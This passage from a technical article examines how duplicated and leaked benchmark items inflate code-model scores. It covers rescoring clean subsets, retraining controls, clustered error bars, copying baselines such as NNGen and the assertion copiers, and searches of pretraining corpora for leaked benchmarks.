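The dataset merges two collections that contain many of the same vulnerabilities. After Yadav and Wilson removed repeats within the test set, 1,615 items remained, and 796 of them also occurred in the training set. They removed those 796 from the test set, fine-tuned the model again with several random seeds, and got an average of 13%. If the model scores 13% on the clean half, an overall score of 44% implies about 76% on the duplicated half. (This is approximate, because the 44% belongs to the original model and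 the original test set.)

Duplicates can also distort the ranking of models. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) compares models that read a bug report and predict how serious the bug is. Of its 2,000 test reports, 159 (8%) also appeared in the training data. A random forest, a much simpler model, was right on 86% of these duplicates and 46% of the other reports. Fine-tuned Llama 3 was right on 56% of the duplicates and 52% of the others, and it still scores higher overall. If the same accuracies held in a test set with more than about 17% duplicates, the random forest would score higher, despite being worse on new reports.

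Soltaniani and Ghafari found a similar pattern in detecting passwords and keys in code. A random forest's Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.89 on the original data to 0.65 when tested only on unique items, while fully fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT's fell from 0.97 to 0.90. They changed the training data as well as the test data, so inflation may not account for the whole drop. Still, in both studies the simpler model gained more from duplicates than the fine-tuned language models did.

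The difference between two models' scores can stay about the same after duplicated items are removed, even if those items inflated both scores. In *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs*, Guo and Huang (2026) fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to write quantum circuits. They counted an output as correct if its structure matched the reference, which is looser than exact match. In one set of 100 problems, 80 had a version in some training split. Their main model scored 82.5% on those 80 and 60% on the other 20. A control model, which had the same amount of training but no structural plan to follow, scored 60% and 35%. Removing the 80 seen problems therefore lowers the main model's score by 18 points, from 78% to 60%, and the control's by 20, from 55% to 35%. The main model's lead was 22.5 points on the seen problems and 25 on the unseen ones,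 but because there were only 20 unseen problems, the interval for the 25-point lead runs from 0 to 50.

### Whether the duplicated items are just easier

Code that people copy often may be easier to predict, so a gap between the subsets doesn't prove that the model remembered anything. Singh and colleagues point out that all such after-the-fact comparisons can show a correlation but not a cause.

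The formula can give a positive inflation even when duplication has not raised the score. Suppose a model gets 80% of short methods and 20% of long ones right, whether or not it has seen them. If 75% of the duplicated items are short but only 25% of the clean ones are, the model will score 65% on the duplicated subset and 35% on the clean one. If half the test set is duplicated, the full-set score is 50%, and the formula gives an inflation of 15 points.

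Something like this probably happened in the evaluation of the speech model *FlexiSLM* (2026). Removing the test prompts that also appeared in FlexiSLM's training data lowered the scores of most systems in the comparison. According to the paper, scores fell because the removed prompts were common factual questions, which are easy for these models.

The simplest remedy is to compare like with like. One sorts the items into bands b by the length of the reference answer and by type of task, takes the gap within each band, and averages the gaps using the share w_b of duplicated items that fall in each band:

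$$\Delta = \sum_b w_b\,(E_{\text{dup},b} - E_{\text{clean},b})$$

In the example above, Δ is zero, as it should be. Multiplying Δ by p gives the inflation adjusted for length and task. For translation and repair, matching on how much of the answer the input already contains also makes sense, since this may affect difficulty more than length does.

The Bugs2Fix results allow a rough version of this test because the dataset is split into two length bands. The implied gap for CodeT5+ is 5.9 points for methods of up to 50 tokens and 3.3 points for those of 51 to 100. Mixing short and long methods therefore doesn't fully explain the gap, although items within each band may still differ in difficulty.

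Another test is to check for a dose-response pattern, where scores rise with exposure. Liu and colleagues, for example, found that accuracy rose with similarity. Another measure of exposure is the number of copies in the training data. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) had a model complete Python functions from its training data. The functions it reproduced almost word for word had an average of 4.8 near-duplicates in that data, compared with 0.2 for functions it reproduced neither in wording nor in behaviour.

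These patterns are suggestive, but differences in difficulty could produce them too, because code with many copies is also common code, which may be easier to predict. On one set of Python functions, Meeus and colleagues compared the model with an earlier version that had not yet trained on them. The earlier version reproduced 1.2% of the functions almost word for word, and the later version reproduced 1.6%.

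The number of passes over the training data is a better measure of exposure, because the test items stay the same while the exposure grows. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) compares two models that rate image captions, one trained on data that included some of the test samples and one trained on data without them. On those samples, the first model's lead grew with every pass, from 2.5 to 10.4 points. On another benchmark, used to measure the general effect of having less data, the gap stayed between 0.5 and 1.1 points. Easy samples alone would not explain why the lead kept growing. Anyone who saved checkpoints during fine-tuning can look for part of this pattern by plotting the two subsets' scores at each checkpoint, though the comparison is weaker without a second model.

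### Retraining without the duplicates

The most direct test is to remove the duplicates from the training data, fine-tune the model again, and score it on the same test items. When Yadav and Wilson did this with VulRepair, it averaged 9% on the full test set, or about 145 correct answers out of 1,615. Even if all of those had been among the 796 duplicated items, the retrained model would have got only 18% of the duplicated items right, compared with the roughly 76% implied for the original. If the original had done well on these items because they were easy, the retrained model would have done well on them too, so difficulty can't explain most of this gap.

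Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, which might itself lower the score. In the VulRepair case, the training set shrank by about 35%, from 6,776 examples to 4,387. But two-thirds of the removed examples were repeats within the training set, so the number of distinct examples fell by only about 15%, which seems too little to explain the lower score. When the cause is less obvious, a good control, used in the image-captioning study, is to train another model after removing the same number of examples at random. If that model's score on the duplicated items stays high, the loss of data isn't the explanation.

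*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) uses a different control for programs that recognise malware from pictures of its code. The experiment kept one test set fixed and removed every training image that was a near-duplicate of a test image. It then drew two kinds of training set from the remaining images. One had a single image per group of near-duplicates, and the other had random images together with their copies. Accuracy fell after the removal, and adding copies did not bring it back towards its original level, so the drop came from the test images that originally had a near-duplicate in the training data.

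Deduplication can change the mix of items in a test set, which is a reason to check what kinds are left. On one benchmark in the same paper, the largest class went from 12.9% of the test set to 29.4%. With code, removing duplicates might leave mostly long methods or mostly one project, and the clean score would then measure performance on a different task.

Retraining can also show that exposure made no difference. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, compares models trained with and without benchmark items that had leaked into a late stage of training. Some scores fell without the leaked items, but scores on a set of LeetCode programming problems were close to zero either way. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked completely, the model did better without the leaked data, possibly because the leaked copies had a different format from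 the test.

Allamanis also retrained his models without the duplicates, and most did slightly better on the clean test files, probably because they no longer used capacity on repeated code. The exception was JsNice, whose score fell from 34.4% to 29.4%, perhaps because it had less training data.

### Margins of error when items come in groups

The usual margin of error assumes that each test item is a separate piece of evidence. Near-copies within the test set break this assumption, because a model that gets one right will probably get the others right as well. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that allows for such groups, or clusters. Leaving out a correction that is negligible except in very small test sets, it amounts to:

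$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g} D_g^2}, \qquad D_g = \sum_{k \in g} (x_k - \bar{x})$$

Here n is the number of items, x_k is 1 if the model got item k right and 0 if it didn't, x̄ is the average score, and D_g is the sum of the differences from that average within group g. If the model gets the items in a group right or wrong together, these differences add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. With one item per group, the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

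If a test set has 200 items in 50 groups of four, and a model gets every item right in 25 groups and every item wrong in the other 25, the ordinary standard error of its score is 3.5 points. The clustered standard error is 7.1 points, the same as for 50 independent items, so the 95% margin of error grows from about 7 points to about 14.

A bootstrap is easier for the inflation itself. It draws whole groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test set, then recalculates E, E_clean and the difference. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, resamples whole groups this way. Test items that match the same training example should probably go in one group too, since remembering that example would help with all of them.

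This matters more when there are more repeats. Guo and Huang's 100 problems contained 98 distinct ones, and resampling by distinct problem barely changed their interval. The 28.6-point gap on the C#-to-Java items has a margin of about six points if we treat all 1,000 items as independent. Grouping the repeats would widen that margin, but it would have to be nearly five times as wide for the interval to reach zero.

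Uncertainty is harder to estimate when the clean subset is small. *Position* (2025) finds that when language models are evaluated on few test items, both ordinary and clustered standard errors give unreliable intervals, and a Bayesian model that represents the groups does better. However, no method will give a precise answer from 20 items. With a clean subset that small, it is better to conclude that we can't tell whether the score is inflated than that it isn't.

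Fixing the similarity threshold before looking at the scores is also important. Singh and colleagues choose the threshold that makes the estimated gain largest, because they want to learn which kinds of overlap matter. Choosing the threshold this way to estimate how inflated one score is would tend to exaggerate the inflation.

### Whether natural repetition should count

Some researchers keep duplicates in the test set on purpose. *DIRE* (2019) introduced a model that suggests variable names for decompiled code, which is source code reconstructed from a compiled program. Many of its test functions also occur in its training data, mostly because different programs include the same libraries. The paper argues that this is realistic, since people who reverse-engineer programs often encounter known libraries. Its successor, *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types*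 (2021), makes the same argument.

Both papers also report the results separately. DIRE recovered 74.3% of the original names overall, with 85.5% in functions whose body appeared in training and 35.3% in the others. By the formula, about 78% of the names must have been in the first group. The overall score is inflated by 39 points, more than in any of the datasets that Liu and colleagues examined.

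Allamanis agrees that duplicates belong in the test set when the tool will encounter them in use. He accepted that JsNice should be trained and tested on duplicates, because its makers told him that people often submit code with bundled copies of common libraries. He also didn't count repetition of only a few lines as duplication, because developers repeat short passages all the time and a tool has to handle them. But most code models are supposed to help with new code. Reproducing an existing file is of little use in an autocompletion tool, for example, because a developer who wanted that file would copy and paste it.

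Much of the duplication in benchmarks isn't natural anyway. VulRepair's came from merging two overlapping collections, and nobody's daily work contains the same vulnerability twice for that reason. Even where the repetition is natural, its share in the benchmark may differ from its share in use. One can allow for this by putting one's own share, q, into the formula in place of p:

$$E_{\text{expected}} = q\,E_{\text{dup}} + (1-q)\,E_{\text{clean}}$$

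If only 20% of the variables an analyst has to name are in functions in DIRE's training data, the expected score is 0.2 × 85.5% + 0.8 × 35.3%, or about 45%. This assumes that the analyst's unseen functions are about as hard as the benchmark's.

The dispute is therefore mostly about how useful a model will be. A model that recalls library functions may be useful, but its score on them is not evidence that it can handle functions that weren't in its training data.

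## Comparing the score with simple copying and with a baseline model

A copying baseline answers every test item by returning existing text, so its score measures how well a program can do on the test without having learned to write code. Rescoring can't measure that, though it can show that a model does better on duplicated items. Comparing the model with one that was also fine-tuned but saw little code in pretraining helps to estimate how much of the score depends on the pretraining corpus.

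### Two programs that only copy

The nearest-neighbour copier uses the fine-tuning data as a lookup table:

1. Compare the test input with every training input, using a similarity measure such as Jaccard or BLEU.
2. Pick the most similar training example.
3. Return that example's output, unchanged, as the answer.

If several training inputs tie, one can return their most common output. The choice must never depend on the reference answer.

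The input copier is even simpler because it returns the test input unchanged. It makes sense only for tasks where the input and output are both code, such as repair, review and translation.

Both programs need the same test items and normalisation as the model, and separate scores on the duplicated and clean subsets. A poor similarity measure will make copying look less effective than it is, so it helps to count how many reference answers match any training output word for word. That count is the highest score any program could get by returning whole training answers.

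The comparison should also record which items each program got right, because two programs can both score 40% on different items. If the model scores M and the copier scores C, the model is right and the copier wrong on at least M − C of all items. Copying could explain the model's success on the items both get right, although the model may have worked out those answers.

Here are invented scores for a test set with 400 duplicated items and 600 clean ones:

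| | Duplicated | Clean | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour copier | 70% | 3% | 29.8% |
| Model A | 72% | 4% | 31.2% |
| Model B | 75% | 15% | 39.0% |
| Model C | 75% | 50% | 60.0% |

Model A is hardly better than the copier on either subset, so its 31.2% is no evidence that it can handle new code. Model B has probably learned something, but 30 of its 39 points come from the duplicated items. Model C may well be copying on the duplicated items too. However, it also gets half of the clean items right, and it can't have done that by returning whole answers from the fine-tuning data. (It could still have met them in pretraining.)

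The copier can score 3% on the clean subset if that subset was defined by comparing inputs, because unrelated inputs can share a stock answer such as `return null;`. If a model scores far higher than the copier on the duplicated subset, it may be adapting the nearest training answer or selecting the one that fits from several conflicting answers.

### Copying commit messages

The best-known case of a copier beating a neural network involves commit messages, the short notes in which developers describe a change to a code repository. Jiang and colleagues had trained a translation network to write these messages from diffs, which list the lines a change adds and removes. In *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation* (2018), Liu, Xia and colleagues (not the Liu and colleagues who tested the twelve datasets) investigated why the network did so well. They read 200 of its messages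 and judged 71 to be good. For 70 of these, they found a training commit with a similar diff and a nearly identical message.

They then built NNGen, a nearest-neighbour copier. It finds the five training diffs whose word counts are most similar to those of the new diff. It then compares those five with the new diff by BLEU-4, which is slower to compute, and returns the message of the best match.

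The copying method NNGen reached a BLEU-4 of 38.55, compared with 31.92 for the network. NNGen took 30 seconds on a CPU, while the network took 38 hours to train on a GPU. About 16% of the messages came from a bot or contained little more than "update changelog". After Liu, Xia and colleagues removed these messages and retrained the network, it scored 14.19 and NNGen scored 16.42. Both scores fell by more than half, so the repetitive messages had inflated both.

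The difference looked smaller to human readers. Six doctoral students rated how close messages from the cleaned data were in meaning to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 4. NNGen averaged 1.46 and the network 1.34, with nearly equal shares of high-quality messages (27.8% and 27.4%). BLEU may therefore have exaggerated how much better the copied messages were.

Researchers have since disagreed about what NNGen's win meant. *Generating Commit Messages from Git Diffs* (2019) takes it as a sign that the training and test sets are similar. Pavel and Rebedea argue in *A Sketch-Based Neural Model for Generating Commit Messages from Diffs* (2021) that NNGen had beaten a weak network. They tried more layers, larger embeddings and better handling of rare words, and came close to NNGen. When they trained a separate network for each common file type, they beat NNGen on the original data but not on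 the cleaned data. They beat it on both only after replacing the names in Java code with placeholders. *On the Relevance of Cross-project Learning with Nearest Neighbours* (2020) reports that ATOM, which combines a network with retrieval, also outperforms NNGen.

Both sides seem to be right. The first network was weak and better ones can beat the copier, but copying alone still scores 38.55 on this dataset. This wasn't the result of an unlucky split. When Liu, Xia and colleagues reshuffled all 32,208 commits into ten new test sets, most diffs still had a very similar one in training.

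### Copying test assertions

Research on test assertions is more directly relevant because it uses exact match. A unit test runs code and checks the result with an assertion, such as `assertEquals(1, patterns.size())`. *On Learning Meaningful Assert Statements for Unit Test Cases* (2020) introduced ATLAS, a network that takes a test with its assertion removed, along with the method under test, and generates the missing assertion. ATLAS got 4,968 of 15,810 right (31%), while a baseline based on assertion frequency got 455 (3%). The paper took this as evidence that ATLAS had learned more than just a few repetitive assertions.

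That conclusion was reasonable, but a frequency baseline is a poor test for copying from similar examples. Yu and colleagues later tried a nearest-neighbour copier based on Jaccard similarity, and it beat ATLAS. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and Improving Retrieval-Augmented Deep Assertion Generation*, compared both with several hybrids, including their own system, EditAS:

| Method | Exact match, older dataset | Exact match, larger dataset |
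|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 31.4% | 21.7% |
| Copy the nearest assertion | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| Copy it, then replace tokens using a network | 43.6% | 40.5% |
| The same, with ATLAS as a fallback | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| EditAS, a network that edits the nearest assertion | 53.5% | 44.4% |

Copying scored 36% on the older dataset even though exact duplicates had already been removed. Assertions in that dataset average only 12 tokens, and similar tests often end in the same assertion. The copying score therefore measures how repetitive the task is, and this repetition may be natural.

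The larger dataset also puts ATLAS at a disadvantage because it adds 108,660 items whose assertions contain tokens that ATLAS can't produce, since they are in neither the input nor its vocabulary. A copier can return any token in the training data. Newer models largely avoid this problem by building words from smaller pieces, so ATLAS's 16-point deficit shouldn't be taken as typical of networks compared with copying.

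Sun and colleagues also counted how many tokens had to change to correct the retrieved assertion, which is a useful check for any model. On the larger dataset, for the items that the combined system left to retrieval, the copy-and-replace method was right 98.7% of the time when the retrieved assertion was already correct, 15.2% when one token had to change, and 0.5% when more than five did. One would expect such a steep fall from a program that mostly copies. If a model can adapt what it has seen, its accuracy should fall more gradually, though items that need many changes may also be harder for other reasons.

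A pretrained model did much better than the copier. In *Generating Accurate Assert Statements for Unit Test Cases using Pretrained Transformers* (2020), a BART model pretrained on English and code got 62% of the assertions right on its first attempt. If the paper's test items resemble those in the older dataset, at least a quarter of them must be ones that BART gets right and the copier gets wrong. BART can't have got those right by returning the nearest assertion unchanged, but it might have made small edits to that assertion or recalled the same tests from pretraining.

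Some later systems include the copier's answer in the model's input. RetriGen, from *Improving Deep Assertion Generation via Fine-Tuning Retrieval-Augmented Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), appends the retrieved assertion to the test before the model generates its own. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Deep Assertion Generation via Joint Training* (2025) describes CEDAR, which puts example tasks into a prompt for the Codex model. Comparing the system with the copier item by item is especially important for RetriGen, because its model can match the copier's score just by repeating part of the input.

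### Outputs that equal the input

Liu and colleagues counted how often models returned their input unchanged and how often the reference answer was identical to the input. The second rate is the exact-match score the input copier would get.

| Dataset | Reference equals input | T5 output equals input | CodeT5+ output equals input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google_S (code review) | 0% | 83% | 31% |
| Android_S (code review) | 0% | 78% | 21% |
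| Bugs2Fix, 51 to 100 tokens | 0% | 71% | 35% |
| Bugs2Fix, up to 50 tokens | 0% | 21% | 10% |
| CodeReview | 1% | 37% | 17% |
| C# to Java | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In code repair and review, an output identical to the input is almost always wrong, so copying the input lowers the exact-match score. Such copying isn't a sign of leakage, because a model that had memorized the corrected method would presumably have produced it.

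A repair model can get a high BLEU score by copying its input. If it receives the version of `incr_list` with the wrong sign and returns it unchanged, its exact-match score is 0, but its BLEU is about 0.82, as calculated earlier. Anyone who reports BLEU on a repair task should also report the BLEU obtained by copying the input.

Unchanged outputs also affect comparisons between models. On Android_S, T5 scored 6.4% but changed only 22% of the inputs, so about 29% of its changed outputs were correct. CodeT5+ scored 15.2% and changed 79% of the inputs, so about 19% of its changed outputs were correct. T5 may have edited only the easiest methods, so its higher rate doesn't mean it edits better. But its low overall score is due in large part to leaving code unchanged, and might rise with different training settings.

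For translation between similar languages, the input copier is too easy to beat because a single different keyword makes it fail. A fairer baseline would also apply fixed substitutions, such as `bool` to `boolean`, and change the capitalisation of method names. Its score would give some idea of how much of the 70.6% on C#-to-Java requires little more than word substitutions.

### Checking whether the model's own outputs are copies

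A copier's score shows what copying could achieve, but finding out whether a model copies requires comparing its outputs with the training data. Ciniselli and colleagues did this for their T5 code recommender, which fills in missing blocks of Java. They fine-tuned four versions on the same collection of methods after removing near-duplicates with varying strictness, which left between 273,000 and 838,000 methods.

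The version with the most exact clones had them in 12.5% of its predictions, all of which were at least two statements long. The share was 2.3% for predictions of at least three statements and 0.1% for those of at least five. Clones that differ only in names and types fell from about 80% to about 2.5% as the minimum length rose from two lines to five. Versions trained on more near-duplicates generally produced more exact clones, but their training sets were also larger, so repetition may not be the only cause.

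Most of the copying didn't help. Only about 12% of the exact clones were in correct predictions. That is still four times the rate one would expect by chance, because only about 3% of all predictions were correct. If about 10% of predictions contained an exact clone, these figures imply that roughly 40% of the correct predictions did:

$$P(\text{clone} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{clone})\,P(\text{clone})}{P(\text{correct})} \approx \frac{0.12 \times 0.10}{0.03} = 0.4$$

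This is a rough estimate, and it doesn't mean that copying produced 40% of the score. The clone detector detects copied lines, so a prediction can count as a clone when only part of it appears in the training data.

Clones were still associated with correct predictions after strict filtering. A training method can differ from the test method overall and still contain the exact block the model has to fill in. For completion tasks, the search for duplicates should therefore cover the missing block as well as the whole method.

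About 65% of the exact clones occurred in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data. Most of the others occurred only in the fine-tuning data, even though the pretraining data contained at least 69% of the training methods. Ciniselli and colleagues suggest this is because the model had to predict complete blocks during fine-tuning but scattered tokens during pretraining. If that is right, a duplicate in the fine-tuning data is more likely to lead to a copied answer than one in the pretraining data, at least for a small model like this one.

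### Choosing a baseline model

A baseline model should differ from the model being tested in as few ways as possible. Measuring how much pretraining on code contributed to the score requires a model of similar size and architecture that was pretrained on much less code and fine-tuned on the same examples with equal care. The best choice would be the same architecture pretrained on other data, but such a model may not exist.

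A much simpler model can help show how predictable the code is. In *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Transformer Models for Code Completion*, Ciniselli, Cooper and colleagues (2021) used an n-gram model, which predicts each token from the few before it by counting sequences in the training data. It completed line endings exactly 42% to 44% of the time, compared with 66% to 69% for T5. For whole blocks, it was right less than 12% of the time, compared with about 30% for T5. The researchers had removed near-duplicate methods from the Java data, so a good n-gram score there mostly reflects how repetitive Java is.

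For exposure to code, T5 is a convenient baseline because its makers pretrained it on natural language. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same splits as the code models, using the 12-layer version of every model. Here are some of the exact-match scores, with the share of test inputs that closely resemble a training input:

| Dataset | Similar inputs | T5 | CodeT5+ | CodeReviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
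| C# to Java | 61.2% | 62.4% | 70.6% | 70.4% |
| Bugs2Fix, up to 50 tokens | 62.8% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 17.9% |
| CodeReview | 0.05% | 18.0% | 30.1% | 30.4% |
| Google_M (code review) | 71.2% | 1.1% | 7.3% | 6.9% |

On C#-to-Java translation, T5 reaches 88% of CodeT5+'s score. Since T5 can't have got there mainly by recalling Java from pretraining, the fine-tuning data must be enough for most of the score. (CodeT5+ could still have reached the same answers in a different way.)

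This doesn't prove that T5 copied. Its fine-tuning data contained the same near-duplicates as every other model's, but also thousands of examples of how to turn one language into a very similar one. Liu and colleagues didn't rescore T5 without the similar items, and its overall score is compatible with very different results on the similar and clean items. With 612 similar items and 388 clean ones, T5 could have reached 624 correct answers by getting every similar item right and only 3% of the clean ones, or every clean item right and 39% of the similar ones. Anyone with T5's outputs could score the two subsets separately in minutes and find out how it did on each.

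The CodeReview scores show the opposite pattern. There are almost no similar inputs to copy from, and T5 gets only 59% of CodeReviewer's score. Code pretraining must account for up to 12 points here, but we can't tell from the gap whether they come from skill or from recall of the test items.

CodeReviewer is based on CodeT5, with extra pretraining on code changes and review comments. In the same study, CodeT5 scores 28.3% without that pretraining, so the extra stage added only about two points. Those points could come from skill or from leaked answers, and it is natural to suspect overlap because the same team built CodeReviewer and the CodeReview dataset. Either way, that leaves the more general code pretraining to explain most of the gap.

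Part of the gap between T5 and CodeReviewer may arise because T5 more often returns its input unchanged. It did so for 37% of the CodeReview inputs, compared with 14% for CodeReviewer. When the models changed the input, T5 was right about 28% of the time and CodeReviewer about 35%, so the 12-point gap shrinks to about 7. On Google_M, T5 returned 81% of the inputs unchanged, so its exact-match score of 1.1% is very weak evidence of how much a model can learn from the fine-tuning data.

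Relying on one pair of models is also unwise. CodeTrans is similar in design to T5 and was trained on thousands of Java projects, but it scored 52.1% on C#-to-Java translation, ten points below T5. The models evidently differ in more than their exposure to code.

### When a lead over the baseline misleads

If the baseline has the same leak, comparing its score with the model's can't reveal the leak. Duplicates can inflate both scores and leave the gap between them about the same, as with Guo and Huang's two models. A baseline fine-tuned on the same duplicated data can help isolate the effect of pretraining, but not the effect of the duplicates.

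A weak baseline makes a model look as if it has learned more than it has. ATLAS had a tenfold lead over the frequency baseline but still lost to a copier, and NNGen won partly because the network it was compared with was undertuned. Liu and colleagues kept the original settings for their eight models and expected tuning to improve the scores. Before drawing conclusions from a gap of several points, one should give the baseline as much tuning as the model and check that it isn't simply returning its inputs.

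A system that beats a baseline built on the same model may still be relying on leaked answers. In *ThinkRepair*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) use such a comparison to argue against leakage in a system that repairs bugs by prompting ChatGPT with worked examples and the results of failed tests. (The system isn't fine-tuned, but the reasoning would be equally wrong for a fine-tuned model.) ThinkRepair fixed 98 of 255 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java projects, while ChatGPT with a simpler prompt fixed 52. Yin and colleagues conclude from the 46 extra fixes that the improvement isn't merely the result of memorised training data.

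But both systems use the same ChatGPT, so if the developers' fixes were in its training data, both had access to them. A better prompt can help a model recall a fix as well as reason its way to one. Test feedback also gives the model more attempts, and a remembered fix might appear only on the third. The simpler system's 52 fixes could also be recalled, and the comparison wouldn't detect that either.

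Yin and colleagues also found that 24 of the 98 correct patches were textually identical to the developers' own. This count doesn't show how many fixes the model remembered, because a short fix may have only one obvious form, and a model can reword a fix that it remembers. Their strongest evidence against memorization is a test on 44 bugs that developers fixed after ChatGPT's pretraining data was collected. ThinkRepair repaired 19 of them, or 43%, compared with 38% of the older bugs. With 44 bugs, the margin of error is about 15 points, and the newer bugs may be easier, but a system that depended mainly on remembered fixes should have done much worse on them.

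## Searching the pretraining data for the benchmark

Even if a model beats every copier on clean items, its pretraining data may have contained the answers. One can search that data for them if the model's makers published it. Few makers do, so most searches have used the same few corpora: the Pile, a general collection of text and code; StarCoderData, which was used to train the open StarCoder models; and the training data of Olmo 3.

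A benchmark item leaked into a pretraining corpus can affect every model pretrained on that corpus and every fine-tuned version of those models, so it makes sense to check whether somebody has already searched the corpus for the benchmark. One such corpus is StarCoderData, which *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes as about 306 million files, or 816 GB, from The Stack, a larger collection of permissively licensed GitHub code. StarCoderData is still in use, and *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a new model whose training data include a subset of it.

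### From candidate matches to a leakage ratio

As with fine-tuning data, an automatic search such as MinHash proposes candidate pairs and people then read them. One counts the benchmark items that have at least one confirmed match and divides by the size of the benchmark:

$$\text{leakage ratio} = \frac{N_{\text{leaked}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

Counting items rather than pairs is important because a popular solution can occur in dozens of repositories. In APPS, for example, the 193 pairs that Zhou and colleagues confirmed involved only 108 problems. Keeping the repository name with each match also helps, since it often explains how the item got into the corpus.

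A membership filter is a quicker first check. The usual design, a Bloom filter, is a long row of bits that all start at 0. Each string in the corpus goes through k hash functions, and each function sets one bit to 1. To look up a new string, one computes its k positions. If any of those bits is still 0, the string is certainly not in the corpus. If all are 1, it probably is. With n strings and m bits, the chance of a false alarm is about

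$$\left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

which comes to 0.8% for ten bits per string and seven hash functions. The filter is far smaller than the corpus, but it finds only exact strings and can't tell where they came from. Li and colleagues therefore released a tool that runs a quick membership check first and then searches an index for the likely source. A separate tool, "Am I in The Stack", lets developers check whether that dataset includes their own code.

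Searching for short shared strings produces many false alarms. *CIDR* (2026), which describes a dataset of industrial code, removed 907 of 404,720 files because each shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark solution. Of these, 380 matched the same task, a common way of splitting a list in PHP. The paper concludes that most of the removed files were not copies of benchmark solutions. Removing them all was still reasonable because they made up only 0.2% of the files, but 907 would be a large overestimate of the number of leaks.

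Many developers run filters like this before training, and their reports usually name the benchmarks. *Seed-Coder* (2025) lists HumanEval, LiveCodeBench and several others, and reports removing any training data that shared ten consecutive words with them. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports removing files that contained solutions from HumanEval or MBPP, Austin and colleagues' set of 974 short Python problems. Its filter ignored white space when matching, unlike the first StarCoder filter, but didn't cover documentation, arXiv papers or Wikipedia. Such filters don't remove copies of benchmarks missing from the developer's list, and string matching misses copies of listed benchmarks with renamed variables.

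### Eighty-three benchmarks against StarCoder's data

LessLeak-Bench is the widest search so far. Zhou and colleagues compared 83 software-engineering benchmarks with StarCoder's Python, Java and C/C++ files, which involved about 109,000 benchmark items, 46 million files and 1.7 trillion possible pairs. MinHash flagged 6,643 or 6,691 pairs (the paper gives both numbers), and hand labelling confirmed the 1,950 duplicates mentioned earlier. The two people who labelled each pair almost always agreed (Cohen's kappa 0.94).

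| Language | Benchmarks | Leaked items | Mean leakage ratio | Highest | Mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 36 | 606 | 4.8% | QuixBugs, 100% | 2.0% |
| Java | 27 | 816 | 2.8% | BigCloneBench, 55.7% | 0.7% |
| C/C++ | 20 | 108 | 0.7% | CodeEditorBench (one of its tasks), 8.3% | 0.3% |

The means give every benchmark the same weight, regardless of size. QuixBugs has 40 programs, but it accounts for 2.8 of the 4.8 percentage points in the Python mean. It also accounts for most of the 12.5% mean over nine program repair benchmarks, which is the basis for the paper's finding that program repair is the task most at risk. The other eight average about 1.5%. In code generation, 26 of 33 benchmarks had no confirmed leaks.

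The 10.8% leakage ratio the paper gives for APPS is probably wrong. The paper counts 108 leaked problems out of 10,000, which is 1.08%. The count can't be ten times too low, because there were only 193 confirmed pairs. Unless the search covered only 1,000 of the problems, APPS isn't one of the badly leaked benchmarks.

### How benchmarks get into a corpus

By tracing the matches to their repositories, Zhou and colleagues identified four causes of leakage:

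- **A copy of the benchmark itself.** The corpus includes a copy of the QuixBugs repository, which accounts for the 100%.
- **Shared source projects.** BigCloneBench, a collection of Java clones, has 508 leaked items, and 504 of them match one copy of the Elasticsearch search engine. Six of the projects behind BugsInPy, a set of Python bugs, are in the corpus too.
- **Programming-contest and practice sites.** People publish their solutions to exercises from sites such as LeetCode. Matches for APPS came from 36 repositories with "leetcode" in their names.
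- **GitHub issues.** SWE-Bench asks models to resolve real issues from GitHub, and StarCoder's training data also include issues.

The last explanation is less certain than the others because StarCoderData keeps its issues in a separate collection and, according to the paper, the search covered only code files. The 220 leaked SWE-Bench items may have matched for another reason, such as shared source code.

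Searching the list of repositories for benchmark names is a good place to start, since it would have found the QuixBugs copy in seconds. But it won't detect two kinds of leakage described in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, by Matton, Sherborne and colleagues. Synthetic training data can carry over test items from the model that generated it, and developers can overfit to a benchmark by using it to choose between versions of a model.

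### How few problems carry the APPS result

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether leakage raises scores. They had three StarCoder models solve the APPS test problems, without fine-tuning or worked examples, and scored the leaked problems separately.

| Measure | 7B model, leaked | 7B, others | 3B model, leaked | 3B, others | 1B model, leaked | 1B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 3.7% | 0.4% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
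| pass@2 | 8.9% | 1.6% | 7.4% | 0.7% | 7.4% | 0.6% |
| pass@3 | 13.3% | 2.2% | 11.1% | 0.9% | 11.1% | 0.9% |

The largest model's pass@1 is 4.9 times higher on the leaked problems, which the paper takes as evidence that leakage greatly inflates scores. But the percentages suggest that this ratio depends on very few problems. If each model made three attempts per problem, pass@3 is the share of problems solved. On the leaked problems, that share is 13.3% for the largest model and 11.1% for the smaller ones. APPS has at most 108 leaked problems, and only totals of 45 or 90 can produce both percentages. The largest model would then have solved six of 45 leaked problems or 12 of 90, and the smaller models would each have solved five of 45 or ten of 90.

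At the 2.2% rate for the other problems, we would expect the model to solve about one of the 45, so six is still more than chance would explain. But the 95% interval for six out of 45 is about 6% to 26%, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than the one reported.

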